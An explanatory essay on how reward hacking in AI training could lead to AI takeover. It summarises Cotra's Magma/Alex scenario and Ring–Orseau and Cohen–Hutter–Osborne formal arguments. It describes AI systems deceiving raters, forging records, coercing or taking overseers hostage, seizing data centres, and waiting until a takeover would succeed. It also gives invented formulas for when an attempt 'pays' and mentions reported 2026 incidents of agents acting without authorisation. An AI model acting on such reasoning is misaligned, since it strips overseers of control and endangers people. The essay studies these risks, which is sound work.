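# Reward hacking as a route to AI takeover: why disempowering humans might be an effective way for AI systems to collect reward

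## How AI systems are trained on human judgement, and what reward hacking is

Reward hacking is behaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It happens because developers train AI systems using numerical scores, which can only approximate what people want. The familiar cases are modest, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Some researchers argue that the same mechanism could be much more harmful in a capable enough system, because the system might score best by taking control of whatever produces its scores, and any humans able to change those scores would be in the way.

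As an example, an imaginary company that develops batteries has put an AI system in charge of its research. The system picks the projects, books the laboratories and writes up the results. At the end of each quarter, the managers score it from 0 to 10 on how well they think the research is going, and the developers train the system on that score. Such a job is plausible. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a similar system that gives business advice. Its scores depend partly on how promising its ideas sound and partly on how things go when people act on them.

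### Training by score

Developers train AI systems on human judgement using reinforcement learning. The system tries something, and a grader, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, gives it a score called the reward. The training process then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely, and the process repeats. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on the blog Cold Takes, that developers who train a system this way end up with something good at the task but mostly can't see how or why it is good.

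Developers divide training into episodes. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward, which in the battery company means one quarter's work. Where a grader gives several scores along the way, training adds them up and treats the total as the reward:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the score at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The sum leaves out anything after step $T$. If the developers treated a whole year as one episode, a decision in January that lowered the first quarterly score and raised the other three could still increase the total. If each quarter were a separate episode, the system would get no credit for the later gains.

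Training can reinforce a behaviour without the system knowing about the reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit inside an AI system that makes it grab rubbish whenever some is near. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even if nothing in the circuit represents reward.

### Where the scores come from

Having a person rate every attempt is slow and expensive. Developers of language models therefore often collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rest. Typically the raters see two answers and pick the better one. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to those choices. Each answer gets a number $s$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

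$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and has about a 73% chance of preferring an answer that scores one point higher. Once the model fits the raters' choices, developers use its score $s$ as the reward for answers that no rater has seen, so the language model trains on a guess about what people would have preferred.

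Mathematics and programming often need no raters, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. For work that is harder to check, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model goes through one by one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write the reward from a rubric as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

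where $v_j$ is 1 if the grader thinks criterion $j$ applies and 0 if not, and the weight $w_j$ is negative for faults. Say the battery company's rubric gives 5 points for a working prototype, 3 for staying within budget and minus 4 for skipping a safety check. A quarter with a prototype, a sound budget and no skipped check earns 8/8, or 1. If the laboratory skipped the check and the grader notices, the reward drops to 4/8. If the laboratory skipped the check and the grader doesn't notice, the reward is 1 again.

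Developers combine these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, lists fixed rules for logic and code, model-based checking for science questions, and a reward model trained on preferences for tasks with no checkable answer. For research reports, a language model marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Plesner and colleagues put an "oracle" that would always judge correctly at the top of their scheme, but they call it unattainable because human raters disagree with each other and even with themselves. Their results also show that an imperfect grader can be good enough for ordinary purposes. One inexpensive grader produced on average 95% of the improvement of the best grader in their pool, at about 1% of the grading cost of their reference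 judges. These results are only partly reassuring, because the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and language models also judged the final results, so a blind spot common to all the judges would not have shown up.

A more careful grader doesn't help when the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubrics. Even when a stronger model checked answers against the criteria, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained version, while judges without it preferred the original.

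Human judges have a related weakness, and Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes explains why training leads systems to exploit it. A system that gives whatever answer the judge will believe scores as well as an honest one when the judge is right, and better when the judge is wrong. Over many rounds, training therefore favours the system that tells the judge what he or she will believe. Adding a panel of auditors changes whom the system has to convince, but training still rewards it for fooling them. At the battery company, if the managers are attached to a project that is making no progress, an accurate report on it loses points.

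### Judging results or judging steps

The managers in the example give one score at the end of the quarter, based on the state of the research. This is outcome-based judgement. They could instead score each decision as the system makes it, judging whether an experiment is worth running or a supplier is a sensible choice. Researchers call this process-based, or step-based, judgement.

Much current training rewards AI agents mainly for outcomes. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes an agent that researches questions over many rounds of searching. A judge model gives the agent's final answer a score $a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $\max\{0,\, a + b - p\}$, where $b$ is a bonus for finishing and $p$ is the total penalty for habits such as giving up early. Apart from a few such rules, how the agent reaches its answer doesn't affect the reward.

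Even in school arithmetic, a model trained only on final answers can reach correct ones through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model only on whether its final answers were right and another on complete worked solutions. Their error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. But among solutions with correct answers, human checkers found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the other. The 19.8% figure is rough, ranging from 7.9% if both raters had to object to 31.7% if one objection was enough. One solution reached the correct answer of 12 face masks through the nonsensical step that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

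In arithmetic, a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, so judgements of the steps and of the result tend to agree. Uesato and colleagues expect them to differ more in other tasks, since manipulating a customer, for example, can raise the satisfaction the customer reports.

A drawback of judging steps is that the judge has to understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where measuring a finished chip's size and power consumption is straightforward, but judging each choice in the layout takes an expert. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, compares the two approaches for a business adviser. The outcome-based version learns to take actions that look good in hindsight, while the process-based version learns to take actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. A company that hopes its system will discover things its managers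 would never think of has a clear reason to prefer outcome-based training.

Judging each step also has benefits unrelated to safety. A single score at the end of a long task gives very little information about which of several hundred actions helped, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, calls this the field's central technical problem. In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained on judgements of each step were better at picking out correct solutions than those trained on outcomes. But a model that scores steps is still a proxy, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that it can be biased and that the system it grades can learn to exploit it.

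Scoring every step also doesn't stop a system from planning around the scores, at least under ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the sum $R$ credits an early action with later scores, training strengthens a harmless-looking action in week one if it makes the managers easier to please in week ten. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the system needs at least two steps together to get the undeserved score.

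### Four ways to a high score

The system at the battery company can get a good score by doing the work. It runs sensible experiments, the batteries improve, and the managers notice.

An AI system can also make poor work look good. It might favour projects that show quick progress but stall a year later. It might also write a report in which every figure is true, but put a failed trial in an appendix and tell each manager what they hope to hear. Ought says the underlying problem is that proxies don't fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good".

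It can also tamper with the record of results. It can change the measurements in the laboratory's database, so that honest managers who examine the evidence carefully reach the wrong conclusion, or it can change the managers' score after they enter it.

Finally, it can control the managers. It could threaten them, or make the company so dependent on it that nobody dares to give it a low score, or shut them out of the scoring and give itself a 10 every quarter.

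Everything on this list except doing the work counts as reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues define it as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood what was going on. Reward tampering is a narrower term. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use it for improper influence on the reward process itself, either on the calculation of the reward or on the information used to calculate it. They exclude gaming the rules. In their account, tampering breaks the connection between the reward the designers intended and the reward the system receives.

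The boundary between gaming and tampering is blurry when the grader is a person. A flattering report is gaming and a forged measurement is tampering, but a system that spends a year persuading its managers to expect less is harder to classify. Uesato and colleagues count a closely related case as tampering, in which an assistant steers its users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Changing a score can strengthen the behaviour only if training uses the changed score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that editing an archived score after training has already used it has no such effect.

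Controlling the managers is an extreme form of tampering, but one company's managers can call the police, go to court or ask the developers to switch the system off. It becomes a takeover only when AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse. "Disempowerment" is the same event from the human side. It need not involve killing anyone, and Karnofsky's description of humanity's defeat includes AI systems "containing" people so that they can't interfere. The deployed system in Cotra's essay can raise its reward in ways ranging from delivering real discoveries, through altering records, to coercing people and seizing the reward directly.

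### Hacking without seeking, and seeking without hacking

Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, while reward-seeking is a way of choosing how to behave. A system seeks reward to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, the definition used in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A reward-seeker is a system whose behaviour is mainly governed by such beliefs. It might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

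Højmark and colleagues give an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had received extensive reinforcement learning but no safety training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text next to the request showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, then returned 4. The transcript illustrates reward-seeking, but because they chose it by hand, it isn't evidence of how common the behavior is.

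The model in that transcript was both seeking reward and hacking it, but either can happen alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the post that accompanies the paper, describes a model that hacks reward without seeking it. The model has a fixed habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Training strengthened the habit because it scored well, and the model never has to think about a grader. The battery company could instead have a system that seeks reward without hacking it. A system that cares only about its score, and believes that the managers check everything, might do excellent, honest research. To the managers, it would look just like a system that cares about batteries. The two systems would behave differently once getting a high score conflicted with doing good research.

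Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It describes how such motives might lead to human disempowerment, and calls this analysis "inherently speculative". For the battery company, the question is under what conditions controlling the managers becomes the best way to score well.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose that making mediocre work look good scores 8 every quarter, control of the managers would score 10, and a failed attempt at control scores 0. If only the current quarter counts, an attempt has a higher expected score than making mediocre work look good when its chance of success is above 80%. Now suppose that training adds up the scores from forty quarters without discounting, that control lasts once the system has it, and that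 the managers carry on as before after a failed attempt. The attempt then has the higher expected total at any chance of success above about 9%. If the managers instead switch the system off for good after a failed attempt, so that it scores nothing from then on, the threshold goes back to 80%.

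## The argument that a reward-maximising AI would eventually seize control

In 2022 Cotra argued that a company could train an AI system on human judgement, work hard to make it behave well, and still end up with one that would take control from humans once it could. She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold.

Under Cotra's "racing forward" assumption, AI companies keep trying to train the most powerful systems they can, and don't pause before those systems could defeat humanity. Under the "HFDT scales far" assumption, human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) can produce systems that do scientific research on their own, given bigger models and harder tasks. HFDT is reinforcement learning on many kinds of difficult work, with people judging much of it. Under the "naive safety effort" assumption, companies put real effort into everyday safety but take only the most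 obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra thought it plausible that the method would scale. She assumed, but didn't claim, that companies would race and that their safety efforts would be naive, to see what would happen without special countermeasures. In the comments on the essay, she put her overall probability of "doom" from AI at about 25%, which is lower than the conditional figure, and she thought companies might still change course.

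### Alex in the lab

The argument takes the form of a story about an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a single model called Alex to do research and development at a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at their computers. It then uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles and strategy games to programming. During this "lab" phase, Alex has no direct access to the internet, and Magma's engineers can easily shut it down or restore an earlier version.

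Cotra thought this exact scenario was very unlikely. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and no clear line between training a system and using it. She chose the simple version because it makes the reasoning easier to follow, and she thought the reasoning would mostly apply to messier cases too.

Magma's training makes Alex broadly competent. A model that plays only one video game can do well by memorising sequences of moves, but memorising doesn't work when tasks vary and keep presenting new problems. Training on such tasks strengthens a general understanding of the world and the ability to make plans that nobody at Magma would have thought of. Magma wants this because a system that can only repeat known procedures won't make discoveries.

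Alex also comes to understand its own position, which Cotra calls situational awareness. She describes this as a matter of degree: a video game character has none, a dog knows it is less likely to get in trouble for stealing food when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren know a fair amount about how their teachers mark. She expects Alex to be more like a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner. Its training would provide plenty of evidence about its position. People's ratings reveal what they like and what they overlook, and machine learning research, one of the jobs Magma wants Alex to do, requires detailed knowledge of how companies train models like Alex. Magma could try to censor this information, but that would make Alex much less useful.

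Once Alex understands its raters, honesty is no longer the best way to score well. Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet about it. Magma's raters are presumably also certain of some things that are false. Less obviously, Alex might please managers by making a supply chain cheaper to run from day to day, while also making it more likely to fail in a rare shortage, which they wouldn't notice until it happened. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", meaning that Alex knowingly does whatever scores well, even when that conflicts with what Magma intended.

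Magma's standard remedies include hiring more careful raters, asking Alex to justify its decisions, varying the training tasks, setting up situations that tempt Alex to misbehave, and penalising any misbehaviour it finds. Cotra expects these to work well enough that Alex passes every safety test and is fit to sell, but not to make honesty the highest-scoring strategy. One proposal is to have better-informed people judge how honestly Alex treats less-informed people. She caricatures it as a chain in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders rate it, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders rate it, and so on. Alex would realise that the chain has to end with the best raters Magma can afford, and could behave as though those raters were always watching, but they would still have blind spots. Even if Magma removed every opportunity to gain from dishonesty, an honest strategy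 would only score the same as playing the training game.

Training might still produce an honest system if honesty is simpler to learn, or if Alex picks it up early and keeps it. Cotra considers this a bad bet, because training would have to be powerful enough to create a research scientist yet too weak to replace a strategy that reliably scores less than an obvious alternative. She would change her mind if researchers had many results like showing that a model can recognise red, rewarding it for approaching red objects, and correctly predicting that it will go to purple ones instead. This test is demanding and somewhat one-sided, because a critic can doubt that Alex would end up reasoning about reward even if they cannot predict exactly what it would do instead.

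None of this makes Alex dangerous in the lab. Cotra compares the harm to what consultants, advertisers and politicians routinely do when they tell people what they want to hear. She worries that training hasn't produced "straightforward honesty and obedience", and that whatever it has produced will soon operate with far fewer restraints.

### Deployment

Magma is satisfied with the safety tests and deploys hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex. The copies have internet access and can spend money or operate machinery if their work requires it. Magma keeps training Alex on the copies' results.

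The copies of Alex improve computer chips, do machine learning research and earn money that Magma spends on more hardware. Each leads to more or better copies, which do still more research. Cotra says Magma's staff would soon be like a person from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They could no longer judge particular decisions, such as how many widgets a factory should make this quarter. They would have to base the reward on crude signs, like whether profits are going up and whether people seem better off.

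Deployment changes which strategies earn the most reward. In the lab, Alex does well by performing its tasks, appearing trustworthy and occasionally misleading someone. Its options are limited, and a human who notices something wrong can step in. After deployment, Alex has far more ways to affect its reward, and humans have much less control over Alex. In particular, it now has the option of taking over the process that produces the reward and stopping anyone from taking it back.

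If Alex seized control, it could give itself the maximum reward indefinitely. Cotra argues that it could never expect this from humans, because training works by rewarding better results more than worse ones. If the battery company's managers scored every quarter 10 out of 10 regardless of what happened, training would have nothing to reinforce. Humans also make mistakes, and will sometimes give good work a low score. So as long as humans are in charge, Alex misses out on some reward.

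The point about training holds only because Magma keeps training the copies after deployment. It also doesn't show that the missing reward has to be large. A company could score ordinary good work at 99% of the maximum and keep the last 1% for outstanding results.

### When an attempt would pay

Cotra puts no numbers on the choice between cooperating and attempting a takeover, but a simple invented model shows how it would work. Suppose that the reward in each period normally lies between 0 and 1, and that a system which leaves humans in charge earns $h$ on average. A successful takeover pays 1, a failed attempt pays $f$, and the chance of success is $p$. The expected reward from an attempt is

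$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times f$$

This is higher than $h$ when

$$p > \frac{h - f}{1 - f}$$

If a failed attempt earns no reward, then $f = 0$ and the threshold is simply $h$. A system that earns 0.6 from humans gains by trying when its chance of success is above 60%, and one that earns 0.9 needs a chance above 90%. The 80% threshold for the battery company used the same formula, with $h = 0.8$. If humans instead punish failure with a reward of −1, the system that earns 0.9 needs a chance of success above 95%. If humans always gave the full reward of 1, the threshold would be 1 and no attempt would increase the system's expected reward, so much of the argument depends on whether humans can do this.

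Cotra's argument depends on $p$ changing over time. While Alex is in the lab, $p$ is close to zero and an attempt would be foolish. As the copies multiply and improve, $p$ rises, and humans cannot lower it again because they understand less and less of what is going on. Alex can therefore go from cooperating to attempting a takeover without any change in its motives.

The model covers a single period, so it leaves out lasting control and permanent shutdown, which moved the threshold so much in the battery example. It also treats $p$ as known, but a real system would have to estimate its chances, and an overconfident one might try to seize control too early. A system that expects its chances to improve might do better to wait even when it is already above the threshold. The model also leaves out other actors. Humans might discover the preparations, and other AI systems might help or interfere.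 Most importantly, the model assumes that the system picks whatever has the highest expected reward, which critics of the argument dispute.

### What "maximising reward" could mean

A system that maximises reward could be trying to get a number recorded on a computer, to have a person enter that number, or to earn the good opinion that leads the person to enter it. All three occur together in the lab, so training gives Alex no reason to prefer one over another. Cotra argues that each of these goals would eventually favour taking control.

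If Alex cares about the number that Magma ultimately records, it needs control of the data centre where that number is stored. Alex could seize the data centre by force, change the data, and then defend the building against people who want to retake it and enter a very low score. Cotra notes that by this time Alex would have written almost all of the data centre's code and designed most of its hardware.

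If Alex cares about certain people entering a high score, it needs those people and can't just edit the data. It could take them hostage, force them to enter high scores, and fight off anyone who came to rescue them.

If Alex cares about people believing that it is doing a good job, force looks less useful, since people held by force are unlikely to think that things are going well. But Alex could gain control of everything people use to check on it, and answer their requests for records with impressive documents that had nothing to do with what was really happening. Cotra also mentions changing people's beliefs directly, through drugs, brain surgery or cult techniques. Either approach would still be a takeover, even if the people living under it were content.

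One reader of Cotra's essay objected that seizing the reward should be much easier than seizing control of humanity, since Alex would need only Magma's data centres or perhaps the company itself. Cotra told another reader that by takeover she meant the steps AI systems would take to stop humans from regaining control, and pointed out that humans could physically destroy the data centres. She thought some violence was likely but wasn't confident that it would include killing everyone. She found it entirely plausible that AI systems which were already secure would leave the Earth alone, because they would give up so little by doing so. On this view, Alex disempowers humans because they can interfere with its reward, and how far it needs to go depends on how much they can interfere.

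### Takeover as successful generalisation

Engineers usually worry about AI systems failing in conditions they weren't trained for. A model that learned to recognise objects in clear photographs may do badly with dark or blurry ones. Larger models trained on more varied data tend to cope better, which helps with many safety problems. For example, a model that has learned not to make racist remarks in one kind of conversation is more likely to avoid them in others.

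Cotra argues that an AI would take over because it generalises well. In her scenario, a model called Alex learns in training to look for whatever gets the most reward in its current situation. It does the same after deployment, when taking over is what gets the most reward. She therefore expects the problem to get worse as models improve.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from training that never includes a takeover. In the comments, Cotra agreed that Alex would have to work out that seizing a data centre would bring reward, without ever having been rewarded for trying it. She replied that capable systems are supposed to handle unfamiliar situations well. But the lab record also fits a system that has learned particular ways of pleasing people and keeps using them. Cotra says one thing that could change her mind is a convincing case that Alex would carry over its habits instead of a goal.

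### Other motives

Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would not end up pursuing reward at all. She compares training to human evolution, which selected people for having surviving offspring but left them wanting friendship, money and prestige. Alex might similarly end up with a mixture of drives that helped it score well at some stage of training.

Cotra would worry whatever Alex wanted, because Magma decides which copies to run and keeps adjusting them to suit its own purposes. She compares Magma to people trying to control a technologically advanced alien species by deciding which of its members survive and how it evolves. She thinks nearly any interests the aliens had would be better served by escaping that control.

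Cotra accepts that training could produce an exception, a system that wants to help people, and even that a drive to be helpful is likelier than a completely random goal, because it would have earned reward early on. But training would have pushed this system, like any other, to flatter and mislead its raters. By the end of the lab phase it would behave exactly like a system with quite different aims, so Magma's tests couldn't distinguish them. Moral rules might not prevent a takeover either. Cotra thinks Alex could have scruples that made it avoid unnecessary casualties, but that it would leave humans in full control indefinitely only if it followed rules to an extreme degree.

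This part of the argument implies that many more systems could be dangerous, but it requires more than a motive Magma didn't intend. A system that only wanted to finish its current task neatly, and did not care what happened afterwards, would have little use for a data centre and even less reason to fight a war. The comparison with aliens assumes that Alex has lasting interests that more freedom and resources would advance. Karnofsky makes a similar assumption in his essay on Cold Takes, where he argues that controlling the world is useful for almost any aim, but describes the dangerous aims as both unintended and ambitious.

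### Why punishing warning signs could teach patience

Magma might get a warning if Alex misjudged its chances, tried to seize control too early and got caught. Under the "naive safety effort" assumption, Magma would respond with the tools it already has. It would give the attempt a large negative reward, search past records for similar behaviour and penalise that too, and then train Alex on artificial situations that resemble the one where it misbehaved.

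Cotra expects the bad behaviour that Magma can detect to drop sharply after this, but for the wrong reason. Humans penalise only the attempts they discover in time, so the lesson that best fits the penalties is to avoid anything humans might later punish. That lesson doesn't rule out a quick and decisive coup, because nobody could punish the AI afterwards. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues more generally that companies can correct only the behaviour they notice, and so may be training AI systems to be more patient and better at deception.

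The threshold formula gives a rough idea of this. An attempt pays when its chance of failure is below

$$\frac{1 - h}{1 - f}$$

With $h = 0.9$, a system can accept a 10% chance of failure if failing means losing only that period's reward. With a penalty of −1 the acceptable risk falls to 5%, and with a penalty of −9 it falls to 1%, but it never reaches zero as long as $h$ is below 1. Heavier penalties make the system wait for a better opportunity, so humans see fewer attempts. The delay gives humans time to develop better methods, but it helps much less if they take the lack of attempts as proof that the penalties worked.

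If Magma corrects scores after the fact, Cotra thinks Alex would learn to care about the score left in the records once the revisions are finished. Carl Shulman, one of the people she credits for the essay's arguments, argued in the comments that changeable past scores give an AI system a reason to care about who will control the records in future, even if each of its tasks is short. The system could hope to raise all its old scores to the maximum. It might also fear that other AI systems would lower its scores as a punishment if they took over without its help.

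Cotra offers this as a prediction, without experimental support, and explains why an experiment would be difficult. Nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over the world, and a capable system might recognise a fake one. It could wait for an event too difficult for humans to stage, such as the factoring of an extremely large number. Until then, a model that had become safe would produce the same test results as one that had only become careful. She expected both sides of the debate to keep citing the same evidence for years.

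### What the argument needs

Several conditions have to hold together for the story to end the way Cotra says it does:

- AI systems become capable enough, individually or as a group, that an attempt to take control would probably succeed.
- They understand how people train and score them.
- Training leaves them pursuing reward, or some other aim that control would serve, and they continue to pursue it in situations they never met in training.
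- Their concern for reward extends far enough into the future for a takeover to be worth the trouble.
- What humans give them falls short of what they could take by enough to justify the risk.
- The copies work together, or at least don't expose one another.
- Humans neither catch the attempt in time nor change their methods before it happens.

Cotra's scenario simply includes some of these. For instance, she describes an "Alex civilization" that acts more or less as one, and she spends little time on the possibility that one copy might report another. She also says she isn't confident that even the conditional claim is right.

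### Cotra's assumptions in 2026

The "racing forward" assumption only partly describes 2026. In August OpenAI paused some of its work after a series of security incidents involving AI agents. Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), but within weeks it had paused some training too (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Companies in Cotra's scenario do nothing like this. But Axios also noted that neither company was stopping, and Fortune (2026) described them as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers to a rival. The assumption concerns whether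 they would stop before their systems could defeat humanity, which is still unknown.

The "HFDT scales far" assumption looks much more plausible than it did in 2022. METR, an AI evaluation organisation where Cotra now works, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research had probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems. Anthropic had defined "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and had said in early November that it might soon reach that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating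 AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that it already had.

AI can speed up research but is still some way from doing it without people, and forecasters disagree about how long that will take. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In a debate hosted by Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

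Training has also changed somewhat since Cotra wrote, in that the graders are now often language models, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts). This still fits Cotra's definition, which allowed for rewards from other models. Her hostage scenario fits less well, because a system scored by software has no rater to threaten. The main human obstacle would be the people who can change the software.

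The division between lab and deployment has not held up either, and Cotra never expected it to. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In Patel's 2026 interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she called the motives they showed significantly closer to AI takeover than those of six months earlier.

Of the three assumptions, "naive safety effort" is the furthest from what the leading companies are doing. Magma barely considers the risk of losing control of its systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI say openly that they are worried about it. Axios reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that monitoring the company's models would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run them, according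 to TechSpot.

Their execution has been less impressive. Monitoring often relies on reading a model's chain of thought, which works best when training never rewards the model for how that reasoning looks. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that graders like. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process while training its Mythos model, and that the same error affected two other models before anyone noticed. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its models, although Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

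It is also hard to tell whether the extra effort is working. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there is still no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, which check how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but she says it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Magma had the same problem with Alex, which passed all of its safety tests.

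## The formal argument that advanced agents would take control of their reward

Cotra imagines a company taking an AI from the lab to deployment. Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion more abstractly, by working out what an idealised agent would do if it could interfere with its own reward. They usually start from AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer program can express, discards those that contradict its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it reasons so well that nobody can attribute its harmful behaviour to a mistake.

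### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied four variants of this agent, each with access to a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also writes a program for the box, which can change what the agent is about to observe. This is similar to a robot being able to edit its own camera feed.

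One of the variants tries to maximise reward, which arrives as part of what it observes. It can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever is happening outside. Let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will use the box once

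$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that normally averages 0.8 would start using the box by the time it was 83% sure that it had one. It would probably start sooner, because the formula assumes that if there is no box, an agent gets nothing if it tries to use one and a perfect score if it doesn't.

The goal-seeking variant can judge success only from its observations, so it uses the box to show itself observations that look like success. The prediction-seeking variant uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking variant mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggested that this might be the best design for a general AI. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objected that knowledge-seeking agents are very specialised, and looked for a solution suited to many kinds of agent. Hibbard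 also pointed out that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs.

Up to this point nothing can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the world, where other things can change it. In the simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that sets the box to deliver 0. An agent that always sets the box to 1 can lose reward only if something changes its code, so the ideal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive, meaning to keep its code intact.

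An agent could survive without taking control of people. Ring and Orseau mention that the goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding or negotiating, as well as by eliminating threats. They also argue that an agent whose only goal is survival will sometimes become so cautious that it stops exploring. Showing that an agent protecting its reward would end up controlling people requires further assumptions.

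### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) sets out those assumptions. Its main example is a magic box with a screen that always correctly shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience what its reward depends on.

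Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a camera reads a number on a box, and the agent receives that number as its reward. After a while, two hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards. On the box hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the camera hypothesis, it equals the number the camera reads. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, respectively, because the camera is closer to the agent. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so more rewards can't show which hypothesis is right.

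To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. It could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The agent then gets a reward of 1, which contradicts the box hypothesis. The test can't come out the other way, because the program passes on whatever the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a problem of distinguishing a message from what it refers to. People send a high reward to tell the agent that the world is in good shape. The agent may conclude that they wanted it to receive a high reward, and no observation can prove it wrong.

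Whether the agent bothers to run the test depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose that it gives the camera hypothesis a probability $q$, that controlling the camera would add $g$ to its reward in each of the $N$ periods it has left, and that the test costs $c$ in lost reward. If control itself costs nothing, the test is worthwhile when

$$q \times g \times N > c$$

With the illustrative values $q = 1\%$, $g = 0.1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the expected gain is 10, so the agent should run a test that requires giving up one period's full reward. In Cohen's example at the other extreme, an agent shouldn't bother with a test if it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

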